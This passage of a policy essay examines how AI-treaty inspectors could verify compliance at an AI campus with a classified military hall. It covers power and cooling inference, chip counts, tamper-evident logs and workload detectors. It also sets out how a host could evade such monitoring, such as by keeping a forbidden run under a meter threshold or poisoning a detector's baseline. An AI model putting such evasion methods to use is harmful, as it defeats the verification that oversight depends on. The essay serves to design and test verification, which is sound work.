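The first team member to arrive takes charge until the chief gets there. The team works in a fixed order, starting with the perimeter, then the host's traffic log of what leaves the site, and then the inspection mandate. This order makes sense because the treaty's early deadlines concern the first two, and a mistake there is hard to repair later.

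The Air Force requirement is not evidence of how well the exercises go, and it does not cover contractors that own their plants. Such a company could still rehearse by asking a few employees from another site to play the inspectors for a day. It could also hide a mock violation to test whether they find it, which the 1989 trials could not do.

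## What an inspection could expose at an AI firm with classified work

As of early December 2026, no treaty gives inspectors the right to enter an AI company and check its work on AI. A chemical challenge inspection could in principle go to a data center, but the inspectors would be looking for chemical weapons.

The United States and China have talked about AI without agreeing to inspections. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) notes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms and so aren't arms control. In November, President Trump and President Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve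 humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the two governments wanted to verify that promise, a data center would be a poor place to do it, because inspectors couldn't easily tell from the servers who approved a military operation.

Researchers are further ahead than diplomats in working out how to verify AI commitments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could check each other's commitments on AI safety, and acknowledges that the methods vary in maturity. There are therefore only proposals so far for what AI inspectors would look at, although the classified work they might come across already exists.

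### Who does classified AI work, and where it runs

Eight companies have agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Oracle. The War Department published the list on May 1, 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6 networks, which handle information up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 networks, which handle highly restricted data (Federal News Network, *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*, 2026).

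Anthropic is missing from the list because of a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on using its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. By September 10 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other companies' models and expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A company that has lost its classified work may still have secrets to protect, because its engineers remember what they built.

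An AI firm's engineers may know a good deal about its classified work. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of papers from contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting", and these prototypes became the basis of tools on classified networks.

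Less information is public about where the systems physically run. The War Department's list doesn't include locations. Amazon has disclosed more than most. In June 2025 AWS had two cloud regions (groups of data centers) for Secret work and two for Top Secret work, according to Nextgov's *AWS launches second secret cloud region for defense, intel customers* (2025). In 2026 it opened one of the Secret regions to contractors' classified systems. The contractors connect from their own secure facilities over private lines, and DCSA oversees them as it would if the servers were on their premises, according to Amazon. Northrop Grumman was the first to use it.

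CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to the big developers, plans to install its cloud inside secure facilities accredited for intelligence work. Constantin (2026) reports in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that the contractor Leidos will handle the accreditation. Such facilities can belong to the government or to a company, and the plan does not specify which.

Who has to prepare for an inspection depends on where the model runs. If a developer's model runs in another company's classified cloud region, inspectors at the developer's offices might find no classified servers. They would still meet the people who adapted the model and could ask for records of that work. The cloud company would have the servers but might know very little about what its customer does with them.

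### What inspectors would want to check

Most proposals start with the chips, because training a leading AI model takes thousands of them and they are easier to count than software. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would send inspectors to data centers and require operators to declare what their chips are used for. It also suggests limiting the speed of connections between chips, so that operators could use them to answer users' questions but not to do a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the network to check this limit.

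*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) borrows portal monitoring from START. The two sides would jointly watch what enters and leaves a data center, mainly to track chips, and cameras inside would show whether anyone had added, removed or altered a chip. The paper also raises the possibility of jointly monitoring network traffic to catch anyone improperly moving a model out.

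*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks of the building's design, modeled on the IAEA's, to confirm that no hidden rooms hold undeclared chips. It also suggests that power use might show whether chips are developing a model or running a finished one.

Inspectors would need records to check a firm's declarations about training, so they would probably ask for logs of training runs and interview the people who ran them. An agreement that restricted what models can do would also require evaluations, which are tests of a model's abilities.

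Each of these checks could reveal something that has nothing to do with the agreement:

| Check | Classified information it could expose | Trade secrets and private data it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | How much computing a military customer has | Custom chip designs and spare capacity |
| Power and cooling readings | When the military customer is busy | The timing and length of training runs |
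| Network connections | Which government sites the lines lead to | How the company links its chips and defends its systems |
| Records of training runs | What classified data went into a model, and for what purpose | Training methods and sources of data |
| Model evaluations | What a military version will do that the public one won't | Weaknesses in the model and, if inspectors get a copy, the model itself |
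| Staff interviews | The existence of a program and the names of people on it | Research plans and failed experiments |
| Cameras and building plans | The layout and guarding of a classified area | Other customers' names on equipment, and the security design |

A company can choose to show inspectors its own training records to settle a doubt, but it needs its government customer's approval to show records of training on classified documents. Other customers' data is usually not classified, but the company has promised to keep it private.

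The same kind of item can be a trade secret in one room and classified in the next. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are normally the developer's most valuable trade secret. If the developer trains a copy of the model on classified material, the copy may be able to reproduce some of that material, so the government is likely to treat the copy's weights as classified too.

Weights also differ from most things inspectors might see at a missile plant because someone who gets a copy has the whole product. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Most of the checks in the table don't require a copy, but any instrument inspectors connect to a server could in principle make one.

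The draft treaty allows sensitive sites to give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated checking. This would help hide anything an inspector might notice while walking around. It would do less to protect a customer whose secret is how much computing it uses and when, since automated instruments can measure both from outside the room.

### An example: a campus with four data halls

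Suppose an AI company has a campus with four data halls. The company trains new models in Hall A, runs its public chatbot in Hall B, and rents out computing in Hall C to other businesses. Hall D is reserved for a military customer and runs a version of the company's main model further trained on classified documents.

Hall D has its own fence, guards and network, but it shares a power supply, a cooling plant and a store of spare parts with the other halls. Sixty technicians maintain the campus, and 12 of them are cleared to enter Hall D. The model came from Hall A, and the company sends over an improved version every few months.

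An assessment like the one at the propellant plant would produce a list of equities along these lines (the second column is an assumption):

| Equity | Status | Owner | How inspectors could learn about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of Hall D's computing, and when it is busy | Classified | Military customer | Power, cooling and orders for spare parts |
| The military data and what the customer does with it | Classified | Military customer | Usage logs, or a conversation with an engineer |
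| Weights of the Hall D model | Classified | Military customer and company | An evaluation with direct access to the servers |
| Hall D's defenses | Partly classified | Military customer | Building plans, cable routes and camera footage |
| Names of the 12 cleared technicians | Sensitive | Military customer and company | Shift rosters and door records |
| Weights of the main model | Trade secret | Company | An instrument connected in Hall A or B |
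| Training methods | Trade secret | Company | Run logs, interviews and Hall A's power use |
| Data and identities of Hall C's customers | Private under contract | Those customers | Server logs and labels on the racks |

Five of the eight entries concern Hall D, but inspectors could learn about most of those five without entering it. For example, they could estimate the number of chips in Hall D from spare parts records. If Halls A, B and C each replace three chips per 1,000 every month, and Hall D receives 45 replacement chips a month, it probably has about 15,000 chips. Portal monitoring could expose this figure even if the company locked up its records, since new chips come in through the gate and broken ones go out.

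The shared model is harder to deal with because Hall D's model started as a copy of the one behind the public chatbot. Inspectors who test the chatbot for dangerous abilities may find a series of questions that makes it malfunction, and the same questions may work in Hall D. The military customer therefore has an interest in the evaluation of a commercial product in another building, and the list should include that interest. Its size depends on how much the extra training has changed Hall D's model, which the company's own staff could test beforehand.

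Inspectors could also learn which technicians do classified work, a smaller risk that is easy to overlook. If they ask to interview everyone who worked on particular nights and the company leaves out the same 12 people each time, they can infer that those 12 do the classified work.

### What the electricity and cooling readings would reveal

Suppose the inspectors can't enter Hall D or meter its power use. They can read the meter for the whole campus, and the company has agreed to show them the meters for the other three halls and the cooling plant. One evening the campus is using 74 megawatts. Halls A, B and C account for 24, 18 and 14, and the cooling plant for 10. The inspectors can subtract these from the total to work out that Hall D is using 8 megawatts, so the company has disclosed the hall's power use by showing them the other meters.

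A single power reading isn't enough to determine how many chips are inside. If a chip of the kind in Hall A, with its share of the surrounding equipment, uses 1.5 kilowatts when fully busy and 0.5 kilowatts when idle, eight megawatts could mean about 5,300 fully busy chips, 16,000 idle ones, or many combinations in between.

Several weeks of power readings greatly narrow the range of possible chip counts. If the hall's highest reading is 20 megawatts, it must have at least 13,300 chips, because fewer couldn't use that much power. If its lowest reading is 8 megawatts and nobody has switched any chips off, it can have at most 16,000, because more would use over 8 megawatts even when idle. So an analyst who has never seen the room can estimate its computing capacity to within about 10 percent.

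This estimate depends on knowing the type of chip. If the hall might instead contain an older chip that uses 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.3 when idle, the same readings would fit 20,000 to 26,700 chips. A mix of chips would make the estimate even less certain, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists data centers that combine old and new chips, or AI chips and other kinds, as difficult cases. A delivery label with the chip's model number, harmless by itself, would remove much of the uncertainty.

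Even if the electrical meters were covered, an inspector could calculate a hall's power use from a flow gauge and two thermometers in the cooling plant, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the plant has to remove. Suppose the pipe to Hall D carries 190 liters of water a second, and the water comes back 10 degrees Celsius warmer. Heating a liter of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, so the water carries away 190 × 10 × 4.2 kilojoules a second, or about 8 megawatts.

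Someone outside the fence would learn much less. According to the draft treaty, power draw, heat and network bandwidth should provide some clues from the perimeter, but this campus has one power line and one set of cooling towers for all four halls. If the total rises by 12 megawatts, an observer can't tell whether the military customer or the public chatbot caused the increase. The shared utilities therefore hide Hall D's activity from people at the fence, though they expose it to anyone who can read the other halls' meters.

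The pattern of power use over time may be more sensitive than the amount. Power use by chips that answer questions rises and falls with the users' working day, which would suggest which time zones the users are in. Suppose Hall D's power use jumps from 8 to 20 megawatts at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, and American forces launch an attack on Thursday. A foreign analyst who notices this once will watch for it again, and might get two days' warning of the next operation.

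The readings wouldn't show what anyone asked the model, what data it had or even which model it was. Inspectors would have to learn those things from the logs, the evaluations or the staff.

The inspectors would still have a legitimate reason to want Hall D's power readings. The hall could hold about a quarter of the campus's chips, and a company hiding a forbidden training run would be tempted to put it in the one building that inspectors can't enter. A long run keeps thousands of chips close to full power for weeks. If Hall D stayed near 20 megawatts for six weeks, the cause could be a forbidden run or the military customer adding permitted training on its own documents, and the power readings would look much the same in both cases.

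## How far the contractor experience carries over to AI firms

Before admitting inspectors, defense plants have identified what they had to keep secret. They then hid it or routed inspectors around it, and offered other evidence about anything inspectors could not see. The question is whether similar preparation would let inspectors check an AI agreement at a firm with classified work without exposing that work.

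Researchers who draw on arms control for AI disagree about how far it helps. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is fairly optimistic. It argues that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that nuclear arms control has already managed, if they first had ways to check hardware without revealing secrets and an early inspection system whose gaps they could close later. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They favor a new international inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with visits as a backup. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more pessimistic, expecting fear of spying to restrict access, restricted access to leave doubts, and those doubts to produce demands for more access.

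*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven would use on-site inspectors, and six would allow challenge inspections. But the comparison leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which include a cleared firm's duties to its military customers. Anyone who wants to know how such a firm would cope has to infer most of the answer from missile and chemical plants, and that inference depends on six premises.

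### Inspectors can check compliance without seeing the secrets

At Magna, inspectors with a tape measure could tell a banned missile stage from permitted cargo. Counting AI chips is similar, because a chip is a physical object that inspectors can identify without knowing what it computes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because few suppliers are involved in making them.

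Checking what the chips compute is much harder. Most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, so inspectors checking a training run could learn which sites do national security work. Even a chip count can be sensitive. On the four-hall campus, the number of chips in Hall D, the military customer's hall, is classified.

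The best reply is to limit what the inspection reveals, as chemical inspectors do when their software reports only whether a listed chemical is present. Daley calls the AI version "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can verify that the monitoring reveals only whether it is complying. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited test tasks, but Daley considers it conjecture that the method would work against a hostile state. The premise is therefore reasonable for counting chips in commercial halls but unproved for checking what the chips do.

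### The firm and its customers can list their secrets in advance

The propellant plant's main secret, the shape of a cavity, stays the same for years, but Hall D receives an improved model every few months. Each new model can change what a test of the public chatbot would reveal about the military version. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, which would force inspectors to keep revising their procedures. The host would need to revise its list of equities at least as often.

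A list also can't cover what someone will infer later from the data. The inspectors at Magna left with measurements of a few motors, but monitors at a data center could leave with months of readings. Daley warns that a rival could combine such data with satellite images, publications and information about hiring, and analyze it again with future AI systems.

A firm could deal with part of this by organizing its list around instruments. It can know in advance what each approved instrument records, even if it can't foresee every inference from the readings. It could collect a month of those readings itself and ask cleared analysts who know nothing about Hall D what they can work out from them. This extends the propellant plant's method of having an accountant walk the inspectors' route. Daley also wants tests of what monitoring data reveals when analysts combine it with other sources. The exercise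 would miss whatever a better analyst could find five years later, so the agreement should also limit how long inspectors keep readings.

With those changes, the premise mostly holds if every customer takes part. The difficult case is a developer whose model runs in another company's cloud, because both companies' lists may be incomplete.

### Preparation time does not destroy the evidence

A chemical plant can have 108 hours between when inspectors land and when they enter. At an AI firm, that would be far too long to leave digital evidence unprotected. A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If the files are encrypted, destroying the key takes seconds and makes them unreadable. A deleted training log, unlike nerve agent, may leave no traces.

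A few days' delay does little harm to a chip count, however, because inspectors at the gate would see the trucks needed to remove the chips. If Hall D's 15,000 chips are installed eight to a server, removing them means moving nearly 1,900 servers.

An AI firm could make later changes to its records detectable by giving inspectors a digital fingerprint of its log each day, before anyone announces an inspection. The fingerprint is a short code that doesn't reveal the log's contents but no longer matches if someone edits them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes checking entries chosen at random from records that a company has committed to in this way. If 1 percent of the entries are false and inspectors can recognize a false one, checking 300 gives them about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

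The fingerprint proves only that nobody has changed the log since the company wrote it. A company could write a false log from the start, so inspectors also need an independent record of what the computers did. Inspectors cannot sample entries that the host withholds, just as they cannot randomly select rooms that the host keeps closed.

Daley observes that if inspectors find a forbidden run after the company has trained and copied the model, other countries learn what happened but get no warning. Inspectors at AI firms would therefore need something closer to permanent portal monitoring than to a challenge inspection. The contractors' practice of taking several days to prepare works only for the physical part of the visit.

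### Other evidence can stand in for a closed hall

A host that closes Hall D would have to offer something else. These are the main candidates:

| Substitute | What foreign inspectors would receive | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed power meter | Whether the hall's power use fits the declared work | Experiments on a single chip |
| Tamper-evident log | A record they can sample and recheck | Designs, and pilots on racks of servers |
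| Trusted hardware | The chip's own signed statement about what it ran | Basic features on sale, but no detailed checks of secret work |
| Cleared national inspectors | The findings of American officials who went inside | Possible now, but easy for a rival to disbelieve |

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson 2026) reports the most impressive result for power monitoring. Kimpson clamped a current probe to one AI chip and recorded its normal work (answering questions or sitting idle). A detector built only from those recordings flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model, including training disguised in five ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

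At that rate, separate detectors on 15,000 chips would raise about 1,700 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy together, but this experiment does not show how well that would work. The test model was also tiny by current standards, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusted the disguise to fool the detector.

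The method also depends on an honest recording of normal work. Kimpson found that adding 18 periods of training, about 90 seconds' worth, to the 340 periods that set the alarm threshold made the detector completely miss one kind of hidden training. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. In Hall D, foreign inspectors couldn't watch the recording being made without learning about the classified work. The recording would also have to include some permitted training by the military customer, which might cause the detector to miss forbidden training as well.

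For a closed hall, a meter that reports much less might be more useful. Suppose both sides seal a meter on Hall D's power line. Every six weeks, it reports only whether the hall used more than 14,000 megawatt-hours in that period. At a steady 8 megawatts, the hall uses about 8,100. A two-day surge to 20 megawatts before a military operation adds fewer than 600, so the total stays under the limit and the surge stays secret. A forbidden run that holds the hall at 20 megawatts for the full six weeks uses about 20,200, which the meter would report as over the limit.

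A cheater could keep the average just under 14 megawatts, but that leaves only about half as much extra power for the run, which would take roughly 12 weeks. Permitted military training could also trip the meter, and someone would then have to look inside. The other meters on the campus would have to report in the same limited way, or inspectors could work out Hall D's power use by subtraction.

Tamper-evident logs are at the small-pilot stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sketches a gateway that would capture all the data entering and leaving a cluster. Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot that records a rack's network traffic and recomputes some of the rack's work to check the operator's claims. Another firm, Lucid Computing, runs test racks that a government-funded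 team tries to defeat.

Recomputing Hall D's work would mean loading classified documents onto a machine that both governments trust and that Chinese experts would presumably have helped examine. The military customer would almost certainly refuse.

Trusted hardware avoids that step in principle, because a chip can run code in a protected area that even its owner can't read, and then sign a statement about the code. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes an assessment that detailed checks are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data". China would also have to trust a chip designed by an American company.

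Sealed meters and trusted hardware may conflict. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists power analysis as a known way to extract secrets from protected chips, and Kimpson's probe took nearly 200,000 readings a second. A detailed meter could therefore be used to spy, which is another reason to prefer one that reports only a six-week total.

The remaining option is to rely on people. American inspectors with the right clearances could enter Hall D, examine the servers and logs, and tell the foreign team only whether they had found a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* finds that methods based on people, such as interviews and whistleblower programs, need relatively little preparation, while a determined state could probably get around today's technical methods. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, recommends government oversight of AI labs as the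 starting point for near-term agreements.

The weakness is that the inspected government would be vouching for itself. It could let the foreign team choose at random which racks and dates the Americans check, but the team would still have to trust the Americans' answers.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that inspectors need not wait for better technology. It proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to each other's AI companies, along with read-only access to messages, work logs and code. It responds to worries about trade secrets by arguing that states can already steal most of them. Some companies may be open to closer scrutiny, though admitting an evaluator they have invited is very different from admitting a rival government's inspector. McKay's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development,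 Sort Of* (2026) reports that Amodei asked AI firms in September to admit embedded outside evaluators.

The argument about theft doesn't work for classified contracts. A company may decide that its own secrets are already leaking, but it can't make that decision for the Navy. Broad human access could work in Halls A, B and C if the firm keeps its classified messages and files on separate networks, but it doesn't settle what to do about Hall D.

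*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that verifying rules on AI in data centers could be possible within a few years, given serious effort. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-specialist's overview from December, says the tools aren't ready yet and concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centers down. The military would be very reluctant to shut down a hall it uses in operations. So this premise doesn't hold for Hall D now, though it may before long.

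### The government has escorts who understand AI

An escort has to recognize when answering an innocent question about cooling or network cables would reveal something sensitive. At a missile plant, the government could draw on officers who had worked with missiles for years, but most people with comparable knowledge of AI work for the companies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The government would have to compete with those AI salaries when hiring escorts.

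The government does have some experts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published in mid-2026, describes the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's largest pool of people who test advanced models. But the center has no regulatory power, and the White House forced out its new director in April after four days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, looks more promising for this job. It has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since 2024, so some of its staff should have the clearances and the technical knowledge.

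A host team could also borrow the company's engineers. The campus has 12 technicians cleared for Hall D. If two groups of inspectors worked around the clock, with three shifts of escorts, six of the 12 would be busy escorting every day. Using them would also reveal to the inspectors who they are. Clearing extra engineers who never work in Hall D would be safer.

The government could probably find enough people for one inspection, but it would struggle to staff permanent monitoring at many sites, which an AI agreement is more likely to need.

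### Rivals would accept the same limits at their own sites

Both sides usually welcome limits on inspectors, since each has secrets to protect. It is harder to say whether the United States would accept a data hall in China that its inspectors could not enter.

Hall D's power use peaks at 20 megawatts. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. Exempting one military hall like this could therefore put as much computing beyond inspection as a secret data center at twice that threshold. If each country exempted ten such halls, inspectors could verify rather little under the agreement.

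Defenders of an agreement can point out that Washington and Moscow also accepted awkward limits. They always made a political choice about how much doubt to accept. Daley recalls that in 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three, and that no technical expert had calculated either number. The talks did not produce a complete ban.

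But Daley also sees a difference between the cases. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because neither side expected to escape the other's weapons. A government that thinks leading in AI could give it a lasting advantage has less reason to accept any inspection and more reason to use a military exemption to get ahead.

Current diplomacy offers little guidance on this question. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how even November's promise to keep humans involved in military AI decisions will work. Shih and colleagues, who include Chinese and Western researchers, propose developing verification methods through research that both countries trust. That seems the right place to start, because each government would find it hard to trust a device from the other's laboratory.

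### What works on the four-hall campus

Applied to the campus, the contractors' methods do well in the three commercial halls and badly in Hall D:

| Method from defense plants | How it would work on the campus | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance list of equities | Review all four halls whenever Hall D gets a new model | Yes |
| Covers, blank screens and planned routes | Hide customer names and security equipment during visits | Yes, but they don't stop instruments |
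| Random selection | Choose racks and log entries in Halls A, B and C | Yes, outside Hall D |
| Portal monitoring | Count chips entering and leaving | Needs separate supplies for Hall D |
| Limited test results | Report only pass or fail for models, and long-term totals for power | Needs new instruments and agreed limits |
| Several days to prepare | Move visitors' routes and brief staff | Fails for digital evidence that nobody has already secured |
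| Other proof for a closed room | Show that Hall D did no forbidden training | Fails for now, except on the word of American officials |

Random selection could also reduce what inspectors learn from the commercial halls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. They could do this in Hall B without reading any conversations with the chatbot.

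Tests of the chatbot need more care because Hall D's model started as a copy of it. The company's staff could run the tests in front of the inspectors and keep the detailed results on site. But the inspectors would choose the questions and remember which ones worked, so the company should try to fix any weaknesses the two models share before agreeing to a test.

### Four steps that could start before any treaty

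The most useful physical change is to move classified computing away from the halls that inspectors would visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that inspections become much harder at military installations because sensitive information might leak. On the campus, Hall D could get its own power line, cooling plant and parts store, or move to another site. The company would have to build power and cooling for the hall's 20-megawatt peak, so 60 percent of that capacity would sit unused on a day when the hall draws 8 megawatts.

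On balance, separation is worth the money because it lets inspectors see nearly everything in the other three halls. The main objection is that it protects the secret without helping anyone verify compliance, and a separate hall is a more convenient place for a forbidden run. Without shared utilities to mask the hall's activity, anyone with satellite images of its cooling towers could also tell when it is busy. Separation doesn't solve the problem of the shared model either.

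A second step is a contract clause like the DFARS one for nuclear inspections, which requires contractors to warn their program managers. An AI version should go into every classified contract at a covered site, even those unrelated to AI, because the nuclear clause misses unrelated neighboring programs. It should also apply to cloud companies that host a developer's models. If eight companies each had five such contracts and sent a quarterly notice for each, the government would receive 160 notices a year. The notices would cost little at an hour each, but the security assessments that followed would cost far more.

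Critics could reasonably object that no agreement exists for such a clause to refer to. The Pentagon could write the clause so that the duty begins when the United States joins an AI agreement or a company takes part in an official trial. Firms could then identify their overlapping customers now but would not have to send notices until the duty begins.

Firms would also need one government office to call. The Department of Defense's readiness program is a good example to follow. A similar office for AI could borrow model testers from the Commerce and Energy Departments and take its security rules from the Department of Defense. Paying a permanent staff of 20 engineers $500,000 each would cost $10 million a year, compared with $2.6 million at the top of the usual pay scale for inspectors.

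Several agencies already want a leading role in AI policy. Asia Society notes that some people see even a voluntary review of models as the start of a licensing system, and they might see this office the same way. Keeping the office advisory, with no say over which models companies release, would address much of that concern. But an advisory office couldn't make the Navy and a cloud company agree, so the White House would have to name someone who could settle disputes before inspectors arrived.

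The last step is to hold mock inspections to test the other steps. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* already proposes trial inspections of data centers. In a useful trial, the organizers would put a disguised training run in some halls without telling the inspectors which. A second team would use the same readings to try to work out how many chips Hall D has and when it is busy. The organizers would then know how much cheating the inspectors missed and how much the readings accidentally revealed.

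Stopping all of Hall A for a day would idle about 16,000 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $770,000, so most exercises should use a few racks while the rest of the hall keeps running.

The results could also teach a cheating government how to avoid detection. Daley suggests having a cleared or jointly trusted panel keep the methods secret while publishing its conclusions and how uncertain they are. Testing before a treaty has a precedent. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. AI inspectors won't have that long, but an American company and its military customers could hold a first exercise without waiting for China's agreement.
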